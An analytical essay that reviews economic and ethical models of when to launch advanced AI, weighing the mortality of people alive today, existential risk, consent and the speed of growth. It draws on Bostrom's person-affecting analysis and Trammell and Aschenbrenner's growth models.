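(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁

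The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero, with p falling at rate r, gives the launch threshold

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the best wait

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is today's transition risk. In the running example, the threshold is 19.4 percent and the best wait is three and a half months, compared with 30 years on the impersonal view. Waiting is worthwhile at all only if safety improves by more than 9.6 percent a year.

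The difference comes almost entirely from the hazard. An individual's risk of death in this model is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the assumed hazard to humanity. Putting 2.5 percent into the impersonal rule gives a threshold of 20 percent, nearly the same as the individual's. The individual's threshold is slightly lower because the years before the launch are also worth living.

Whether a 30-year wait is worthwhile therefore depends on which of the two standards is used. Waiting raises humanity's chance of success from 80 to 96 percent, but lowers the average living person's chance of seeing a successful launch from 80 to 47 percent and their life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 675.

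On the person-affecting view, waiting is sometimes better than hurrying. If the transition risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.5 years, and at 95 percent it is 16 years.

Whether waiting is better in the model depends on how high the risk is. The threshold stays at 19.4 percent while the risk falls towards it, so repeating the calculation next year gives the same launch date. One reader of the paper had worried that the date would keep receding, because the people alive next year would again have about 40 years left and waiting would again be better.

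### Deaths do not come at a steady rate

The assumption that people die at a constant rate is a more serious problem. The 62 million deaths a year amount to about 0.76 percent of humanity, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in the model. Both figures are consistent with 40 years of remaining life, because mortality rises with age and most people alive today will die decades from now. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, which makes a short delay look much more harmful than it is.

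Suppose instead that the death rate among people alive today starts at 0.76 percent and rises by 0.062 percentage points a year. Average remaining life is still 40 years, so the 97 percent limit does not change. But the best wait in the running example is now about seven years, which raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,180. Waiting is now worthwhile if safety improves by more than 2.7 percent a year, down from 9.6 percent.

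People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the mortality rate used in the model for life after a success, and so loses very little by waiting a few years. Someone with a constant 10 percent risk of dying each year should prefer an immediate launch at any transition risk below about 50 percent.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom refines the basic model in several ways, keeping the constant death rate. The table applies these refinements to the running example, and each row adds an assumption to the row above.

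| What the model counts | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 3.5 months | 9.5 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.4 years | 11.6 years |
| Life twice as good after a success | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less the more one has | 11 months | 8.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a success would add far more than the value of the next few decades. But if life after a success would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because the better life is worth less the later it begins. Even an infinitely good future would justify launching at once only if the risk were below about 35 percent. At higher risks, a short wait improves the chance of reaching that future.

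The last row allows for caution, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom makes the value of x years proportional to x^0.74, an exponent based on studies of how people value length of life. In the simple choice between launching now and never, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 93 percent. However, the people in those studies were not choosing among lives of many centuries. The result is also sensitive to how quickly extra years lose their value, and an exponent of 0.2 would lower the limit to 51 percent.

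### The old, the sick and the poor

Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a position known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failure and more to gain from a success, and people who are old or gravely ill cannot wait for the risk to fall. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their shorter life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

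The conclusion changes if a full life is about 70 years and further years add little value. The young would then count as worse off than the old, because they might never reach 70 and a failed launch would prevent it. Suppose a 30-year-old has an 85 percent chance of reaching 70 without advanced AI and a 97 percent chance after a successful launch. If reaching 70 is all that matters, this person should reject any launch with a risk of failure above about 12 percent.

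Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem worthless only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI development would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This shows that very old people value the coming year highly, even in poor health. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone would value a nine-hundredth year as much as a fiftieth.

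### How soon cures would reach people

The model assumes that mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds. Drug development suggests that the fall would take longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company got from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, which often takes several years. In a trial whose results were published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the group taking the highest single dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. When the results were published, more than four years after the company chose the candidate, the drug still needed larger trials.

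AI therefore shortened one stage much more than the whole process. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, making discovery instantaneous saves a third of the total time.

Treatments for ageing may be especially slow to test, because researchers have to wait to see whether people live longer. Suppose a treatment halves the death rate among people who have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and researchers compare 1,000 treated people with 1,000 untreated. After one year they would expect about 5 deaths against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After five years it would be about 25 against 49. A superintelligent system might find early signs in the blood that predict survival, but doctors would still need evidence that those signs were reliable.

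Urgency can greatly shorten trials. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten people had.

In Bostrom's basic model, a fixed delay between a successful launch and the arrival of cures hardly changes the best launch date, because each month's delay in launching still postpones the cures by a month. If cures took ten years to arrive, life expectancy after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100, but the best wait before launching would lengthen only from three and a half months to four and a half.

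Unequal access has a larger effect. If only one person in ten received the treatments, the best wait would be 2.6 years, and the highest acceptable risk, if the only choice were to build now or never, would be 77 percent. If only one in a hundred did, these figures would be 13.7 years and 25 percent. The size of the medical gain also matters. If everyone received treatment but it raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be 11 years.

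### Better medicine without advanced AI

Several readers objected that the paper presents a false choice between superintelligence and the present death rate. Narrower AI systems, which design drugs or analyse scans but cannot act on their own across every field, might provide much of the medical benefit with much less danger.

The launch rule can take this into account. The cost of delay depends on how much sooner advanced AI would bring the cures, not on whether it would eventually bring them. Suppose cures take ten years to arrive after a launch today, but each year of delay postpones them by only six months because narrower AI does part of the work in the meantime. The best wait in the running example would then be about six years.

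Narrower AI could also reduce mortality before the launch. In the basic model, the best wait would be 6.5 years if it immediately halved the death rate, and 24 years if it cut the rate by 90 percent. If it reduced mortality to the level expected after a successful launch, advanced AI would offer no extra years of life, and only a better quality of life could justify the risk.

Bostrom accepts this reasoning and notes that even the prospect of a medical breakthrough could justify waiting. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. But he doubts that near-term AI will cut mortality quickly, because trials and delivery take time. The same delays would apply to treatments invented by a superintelligence, at least at first.

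The paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one reader called a glaring omission. In the running example, a breakthrough five years from now might cut the death rate by 90 percent. Waiting five years lowers life expectancy by about 30 years if the breakthrough does not come and raises it by about 58 if it does, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is at least 34 percent. With the lower death rates that people face in the next few years, waiting five years is better than launching now even without a breakthrough.

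In reply to readers, Bostrom says progress against ageing has been slow, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason why any pause should come as late as possible, when the available AI would be most useful to medicine.

Readers also asked about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve people well enough for revival, but hardly anyone has signed up. If cryonics gave everyone who died during the wait a one in five chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait before launching advanced AI would be a little over two years.

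### Killing most people to save a few

According to a footnote in the paper, p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One reader pointed out that the simple model would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people if it let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but most people would find such a launch monstrous.

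The reader argued that, for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97 percent of people, because the surviving 3 percent can have descendants. Someone who rejects a launch that kills 97 percent of people should therefore also reject one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The objection also applies at lower risks. In the running example, a launch at the individual's threshold of 19.4 percent counts as equivalent to killing about 1.6 billion people.

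Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He said his later models include more of what matters. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

The first reply is fair, although launching at a high risk is still often the best choice in the later models. The second gives a reason why someone might prefer the gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. The third is more convincing when applied to a government that merely fails to stop a launch than to a company that launches knowing the risk.

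A failed launch could also be worse than death, for instance if a few people used advanced AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten led to lives as bad as the lives after a success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97 to 88 percent. The best wait in the running example would lengthen from 3.5 to 15 months.

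### Children and later generations

In a comment on the paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today care not only about how long they live, but also about their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand.

Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations.

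Another reader calculated the effect of such concern if people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the running example, they would still expect to live about 1,008 years, but the wait would grow from three and a half months to almost 11 years. The transition risk at launch would fall from 19 to 7 percent, and humanity's overall chance of success would rise to 92 percent. Modest concern for future generations can therefore outweigh most of an individual's reason to hurry.

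It is less clear how strong this concern is. In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported that most people, when asked without further explanation, did not see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. More people did when told that the future would otherwise be very good. Governments plan decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, but they spend far more on people alive now. None of this suggests that people share the person-affecting model's assumption that extinction matters only because of the deaths of those now living.

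### Whether anyone has agreed

The comparison with surgery omits that a surgeon needs the patient's consent and that a failed operation does not kill the patient's children and neighbours. Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would think it insane to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks the passengers first.

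Medical consent, which each patient gives individually, is hard to apply to eight billion people. If each person had a veto, nobody could launch advanced AI or carry out most other large projects. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later essay, he suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum.

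The risk that one person would accept can also be a poor guide to policy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. At 2 percent each, 35 releases would give humanity less than an even chance of survival.

Someone who is dying might answer that nobody asked for their consent to a delay either. But ordinary morality distinguishes between exposing people to a new danger and failing to provide a cure, so consent matters more for a launch than for a delay. The distinction is less clear when a government forbids a company to develop something that might have saved lives. Bostrom says that the patient would presumably make the final decision about surgery, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it.

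### Giving weight to both standards

Bostrom told readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible position, like a party in a "moral parliament" where several ethical views share the decision. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limited scope a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom tell critics that he was only calculating what the person-affecting view implies, not recommending it.

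The table shows what sharing the decision would mean in the running example. It assumes the constant death rate and scores each launch date by a weighted average of humanity's chance of success and the average living person's life expectancy as a share of 1,400 years.

| Weight on the impersonal view | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Humanity's chance of success | Life expectancy of people alive now |
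|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 months | 19.4% | 81% | 1,120 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 17.9% | 82% | 1,119 years |
| 50% | 6.5 years | 10.4% | 89% | 1,072 years |
| 90% | 21 years | 2.4% | 96% | 824 years |
| 100% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96% | 675 years |

The middle of the table is a better compromise than either end. Moving from no weight on the impersonal view to equal weights reduces living people's life expectancy by about 4 percent and raises humanity's chance of success by more than 8 percentage points. Reducing the weight on the impersonal view from 100 to 90 percent gives living people about 150 more years and lowers humanity's chance of success by less than one percentage point.

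Setting these weights requires first putting both outcomes on the same scale. If each possible future person counted as much as each living person, the impersonal view would decide everything because there would be so many possible future people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against giving the threat of extinction that kind of special weight in decisions about AI. A parliament that gave each view a fixed share of the votes would avoid the problem, but someone would still have to choose the shares.

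The best wait also depends on the death rate. With equal weights, if mortality starts at 0.76 percent and rises with age, the best wait is about 11 years instead of 6.5, and the transition risk at launch is about 6.5 percent.

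## Moving faster through dangerous stages of technology

The earlier arguments for hurrying concern what advanced AI itself could do, such as curing diseases or protecting humanity from other dangers. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly that faster technological progress of every kind often improves humanity's chance of long-term survival, even if many new technologies are dangerous.

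### The time spent at each level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity now lives at a level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The next level is dangerous, with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and the level after that has no hazard. If humanity spends 50 years at each of the first two levels, the cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, which gives a 58 percent chance of survival. If progress were twice as fast, humanity would spend 25 years at each level. The cumulative hazard would halve, and the chance of survival would rise to 76 percent.

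The same sum works for any number of levels. Write A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the hazard at that level and v for the speed at which A rises. Adding up the hazard over time gives

cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) dt

Rising by a small amount dA takes a time dt = dA / v, so adding up over levels instead gives

cumulative hazard = ∫ [δ(A) / v] dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of technology levels lowers the total hazard, as long as that total is finite. If the hazard never falls, or falls too slowly, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In that case, a temporary increase in speed makes no difference, although a permanent one might make survival possible.

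Faster progress can look like a mistake while it is happening. In the example, doubling the speed brings the dangerous level forward from year 50 to year 25, so people in year 30 face ten times the hazard they would otherwise face. The benefit comes in year 50, when they reach safety instead of entering the dangerous level.

If progress stops for good, the hazard stays at the level it has reached, and catastrophe is eventually certain. But that can take a very long time. In the example, it would take 550 years for a permanent stop today to become as dangerous as going ahead at the original speed. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if the hazard will never fall far enough for permanent survival, faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy, because it leads sooner to more dangerous technology.

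### How wealth might buy safety

The formula gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall at higher levels of technology, and Thorstad doubts that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that richer societies will give up more for safety.

In their model, people can consume everything that technology allows, or they can give up part of it to reduce risk, for instance by banning dangerous production methods or paying for disease surveillance. If x is the share they consume,

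hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Here α measures how much the hazard rises as technology improves, and β measures how well sacrificing consumption reduces it. In the paper's numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they instead hold consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety, the share they consume, x, halves, and the hazard falls to half its original level.

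A poor society needs income urgently and will accept some danger to raise it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so eventually they gain more from spending on safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. Pollution sometimes follows the same pattern as countries industrialise and then clean up.

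The model's parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Permanent survival is possible only if γ is above 1, meaning that even unlimited wealth could improve people's lives only by a limited amount. If γ is below 1, people always value extra consumption too much to push the hazard down to zero.

Growth also has to continue. With the paper's example values, including a γ of 1.5, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time. After 500 years, a growth rate that met this condition would still be above 1 percent a year.

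In this example, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the same hazard as in the running example. The hazard peaks at about 0.16 percent some 25 years from now and then declines slowly. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Leaping immediately to the technology otherwise reached in ten years would remove 0.011 from the cumulative hazard and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the danger lasts for centuries, and less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative hazard comes before the peak.

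The prospect of growth can make people more careful even before they are richer, because a better future is more worth protecting. Being more patient has a similar effect. Once safety policy is well established in the example, a permanent 10 percent improvement in technology lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, while a 10 percent cut in the rate at which people discount the future lowers it by about 7 percent. On these numbers, persuading people to care more about the future would improve safety more than making them richer.

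Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. As Harris explains, Thorstad objected that consumption drove the risk in that model, whereas new technology probably drives the most worrying risks in reality. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, which meets this objection. But the model still assumes that β is larger than α, which means a society can always reduce the hazard by spending enough of its gains on safety. If this assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Aschenbrenner had found in the earlier paper that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and research had rapidly diminishing returns.

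Greater danger may also weaken people's motive to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that people become more impatient when they face a risk of extinction, since they are less likely to have a future to invest in. This could delay when a richer society starts to reduce the hazard.

The assumption that leads richer societies to buy more safety also weakens the economic case for taking risks with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world in which AI speeds up growth but the risk of extinction rises with consumption. If γ is above 1, a planner should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth, because people then value extra consumption so little that they would pay heavily for safety and gain little from growing richer.

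### When progress itself is dangerous

The model so far contains only state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

hazard = constant × A^α × v^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ measures how much more dangerous each year becomes when progress speeds up. Faster progress also means fewer years at each level, so the cumulative hazard depends on v^(ζ−1), where v is the speed of progress. The table shows how doubling the speed changes a cumulative risk of 20 percent if policy stays the same.

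| Exponent on speed (ζ) | Cumulative hazard is multiplied by | Risk after doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% |

An exponent of 1 describes Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger twice is equally dangerous whether the pulls are a minute or a year apart. The economist Charles Jones has used this assumption in models of dangerous technology, and Gan uses it for the transition risk of AI. The exponent is above 1 if running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because researchers can't learn from the first before they start the second. It is below 1 if running two at once is less than twice as dangerous as running one. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI.

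Policy can change the result because people may become more careful when they see danger rising. In the model, once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the example's values of β and γ, this limit rises from 1 to 5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it allows one sacrifice to protect against several dangers at once. Suppose people have to halve their consumption for a year to halve the risk from an experiment. Two experiments in consecutive years require two years of sacrifice, but two in the same year require only one. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which can detect an outbreak from any number of laboratories, but wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

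### Stopping before the danger

Stopping avoids a transition risk even if speed doesn't affect it, just as someone who never enters a minefield is in no danger from it. In a model with only transition risk, a complete stop is always the safest choice. If the exponent is below 1, slowing down without stopping is the worst choice, because humanity still takes every dangerous step, but at a more dangerous speed.

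This matters for an objection in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. Humanity may be about to enter a period of very high AI risk, in which case stagnation might be safer than going through that period at any speed. The objection is strong if humanity can stop. If getting through the period carries a 50 percent risk and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, stagnation would take almost 700 years to reach the same total risk. During that time people might find a safer way through or lower the background hazard by other means.

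The objection is much weaker if a stop would last only 20 years. Humanity would then face an extra 2 percent risk from the background hazard before going through the same dangerous stages, and would gain nothing unless people used the time to prepare.

### The safest speed

The December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* was mainly about whether faster progress raises or lowers risk. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on the rate of growth that minimises risk, which they conclude is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, and trades safety for wealth only beyond it.

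A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, explains why an intermediate pace of experiments is safest. Going too fast is dangerous if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace, and going too slowly is dangerous if there is any state risk.

Suppose that, at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk contributes 0.4, with an exponent of 2. If humanity moves at m times today's speed,

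cumulative hazard = 0.1/m + 0.4 × m

At today's speed the total is 0.5, which gives a 39 percent risk of catastrophe. The safest speed is half of today's, which lowers the risk to 33 percent. At a quarter of today's speed, the risk rises back to 39 percent. If the two contributions were swapped, the safest speed would be twice today's.

2PM concludes from the paper that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. This does not follow from the existence of a positive safest speed, because humanity may already be moving faster than that. To tell whether we are moving faster or slower than the safest speed, we need estimates of state risk, transition risk, and the exponent.

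### Speeding up AI alone

The basic result applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it does not cover bringing only some technologies forward. But *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the 2024 version, ends by warning that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Its argument is that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty reduces exposure to danger. That is true only if each step is as safe when developers hurry.

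Suppose, in the running example, that humanity would otherwise launch advanced AI in ten years, when safety research has reduced the transition risk from 20 to 7.4 percent. Given the background hazard during the wait, humanity's chance of success is 91.7 percent. If a leap forward brought both the AI and all ten years of safety research to today, the chance would rise to 92.6 percent. If it brought the AI without the safety research, the chance would fall to 80 percent. The leap would have to bring at least 8.8 of the ten years of safety research to be worthwhile.

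Skipping ten years avoids only about a 1 percent background risk, but it loses research that would cut the transition risk by more than 12 percentage points. If the background risk were higher, skipping ahead could be worthwhile even if it lost more of the research.

Some protections may also depend on the passage of time rather than on technology. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and rival governments need time to learn to trust each other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which such protections improve at a fixed pace and faster technological progress reduces the chance of survival to zero.

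In a similar case, suppose that the hazard starts at 10 percent a decade and that better institutions have divided it by (1 + t)² after t decades. If technology stands still, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology multiplies the hazard by the square root of 1 + t, the chance is 82 percent. If technology multiplies it by 1 + t or more, catastrophe is certain. Stagnation is the safest policy here because institutions reduce the hazard without any help from technology.

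Waiting can also reveal dangers, since some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish what people learn by waiting from what they learn by expanding a technology. In their model, expansion is irreversible, and a company may care less than society does about the harm. They find that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns, or exactly what it wants, gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap need not be low, because waiting also delays the benefits of a good technology.

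Society can also change the direction of progress instead of its speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research while capability advances on its original schedule. In one scenario, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development.

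In the growth models, society spends more on safety as it gets richer. Gan instead finds that safety work should come early relative to customers' use of computing power, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead. The results differ partly because the danger lasts for different lengths of time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, society has about 25 years to get richer before it starts making sacrifices for safety. If the dangerous stage of AI development lasts 18 months, society will not have time to get rich enough to change its priorities.

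### Whether policy is good enough

The argument that wealth buys safety assumes that society weighs consumption against safety correctly, at least by its own standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. The spending would be less than a thousandth of the world's consumption, and it would cut the risk by about 5 percent.

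Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average in a world of eight billion people, at a cost of about $50,000 each. Rich countries routinely pay far more than that to prevent a death. Governments that neglect such cheap protection now may still neglect it when they are richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing progress lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that growth would eventually fund. This standard is reasonable for dangers that build up over centuries, but for AI, a failure of only a few years could be enough if companies built systems they could not control during that time.

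They add that their argument is not a case against regulation, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. They also accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous and that other plausible models might give different results. They advise supporting safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress.

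A delay to advanced AI could meet that standard if research in medicine, energy and other fields continued at nearly its present pace without advanced AI. If most future progress in those fields depended on advanced AI, the delay would slow technology as a whole, and more of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument would count against delaying.

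## Stagnation as a reason to hurry

Technological progress might slow even if nobody delays it. New ideas seem to take more research than they used to, birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and ageing societies may become less willing to change. If progress does slow, a world without advanced AI could gradually lose the means or the will to solve its problems, including how to build AI safely.

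### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) provides the strongest evidence for a slowdown. It measures research productivity as the rate of technological progress divided by the number of researchers, which is estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States, the number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while progress has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The paper reports similar declines for computer chips, crop yields and medicine.

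Part of the decline may come from measuring progress in percentages. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts. An economy that adds one unit a year grows by 1 percent at 100 units and by half a percent at 200, even though research contributes as much as before. But US productivity has risen perhaps fourfold since the 1930s, so this would explain only a factor of four of the decline. The same absolute gain would still take about ten times as many researchers as in the 1930s.

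A second line of evidence is more doubtful. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it was based on. The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that a paper whose reference list is missing from the database automatically gets the highest possible disruption score. When they removed such records, most of the decline disappeared. Reference lists have also grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and its predecessors. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline survives these corrections. Even in their original data, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, and the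 average fell because researchers published many more papers that were less disruptive.

If diminishing returns also made safety research half as productive every 13 years and its workforce stayed the same size, the best wait in the running example would fall only from 30 years to 29. The chance of success would fall from 96.1 to 92.7 percent.

A small field can also offset diminishing returns by growing. If the world spent $1 billion a year on AI safety, that amount could double every 13 years for about 130 years before reaching 1 percent of today's world output. Finding enough capable researchers might be harder than finding the money.

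### A shrinking population

The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had projected a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064. More than half of all countries already have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable. If the whole world settled at 1.5, each generation would be about 29 percent smaller than the last, and the population would eventually shrink by about 1.1 percent a year.

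Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, worked out what this could do to growth in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In Jones's model, people produce ideas, and ideas raise everyone's income. If the population keeps shrinking, knowledge approaches a ceiling:

final knowledge / today's knowledge = (1 + β × g / n)^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate of knowledge, n is the rate at which the population shrinks, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues' US data imply that β is about 3. If knowledge grows by 2 percent a year today and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is 1.9 times today's level, so income per person would never quite double.

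But the model's effects are slow. Compared with a constant population, a population that began shrinking by 1 percent a year today would have 1.1 percent less knowledge after 15 years, 5.6 percent less after 50 and 12 percent less after a century. Most proposed delays to AI are much shorter than that. Amodei's is 60 to 90 days for each model, and the one in *AI 2040* is ten years. World population will probably still be growing when a 15-year delay ends.

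Even a fixed deadline would matter only if it came before the best launch date. Suppose demographic decline left humanity unable to build advanced AI after 50 years. The best wait in the running example would still be 30 years. If safety improved by only 1 percent a year, the best wait without the deadline would be 79 years, but launching at year 50 instead would lower the chance of success only from 84.0 to 83.6 percent.

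The evidence that institutions are becoming more rigid is weaker. New firms made up about 14 percent of US firms each year in the late 1970s and about 8 percent in the 2010s. Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin attribute much of this fall to slower growth in the labour force. However, applications to start businesses jumped in 2020 and stayed high afterwards, so the decline is not inevitable. The number of new firms is also a poor guide to how well governments would handle a dangerous technology. Older voters might resist useful reforms but might also be more careful.

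### A pause is not a world without AI

The stagnation argument is strongest as a comparison between advanced AI and no AI at all. But a pause on stronger models would leave the current ones in use, and people are still learning to use them.

These models already help most where computers can check the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that mathematics and other formal fields may speed up first, because software can easily verify a proof. The computer-checked proof that Physical Superintelligence obtained within three days is an example. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that AI agents have transformed programming over the past year and that scientific research may be next.

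The gains in science as a whole look smaller. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. For a scientist who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours on the same tasks allows about 18 percent more work. At the rate of decline that Bloom and colleagues found, this one-time gain would offset about three years of falling research productivity.

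Faster work at one stage can create a backlog at the next. In the survey, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Experiments and checking now delay more of the work, much as clinical trials delay new drugs. The scientists also reported a shift toward safer questions, which could mean more papers without more breakthroughs.

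Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports its economic scenarios. In these, present AI about doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and AI that fully automated every non-physical stage would raise it up to 15- or 16-fold. A doubling offsets 13 years of decline at Bloom's rate, and a 15-fold rise offsets about 51. The scenarios rest on assumptions and are not forecasts, and they cover two fields that need little laboratory work. Researchers hardly used Claude for physical tasks.

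In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98 percent of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the respondents were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably think better of AI than most scientists do, and the survey measured their expectations rather than whether AI had sped up discovery.

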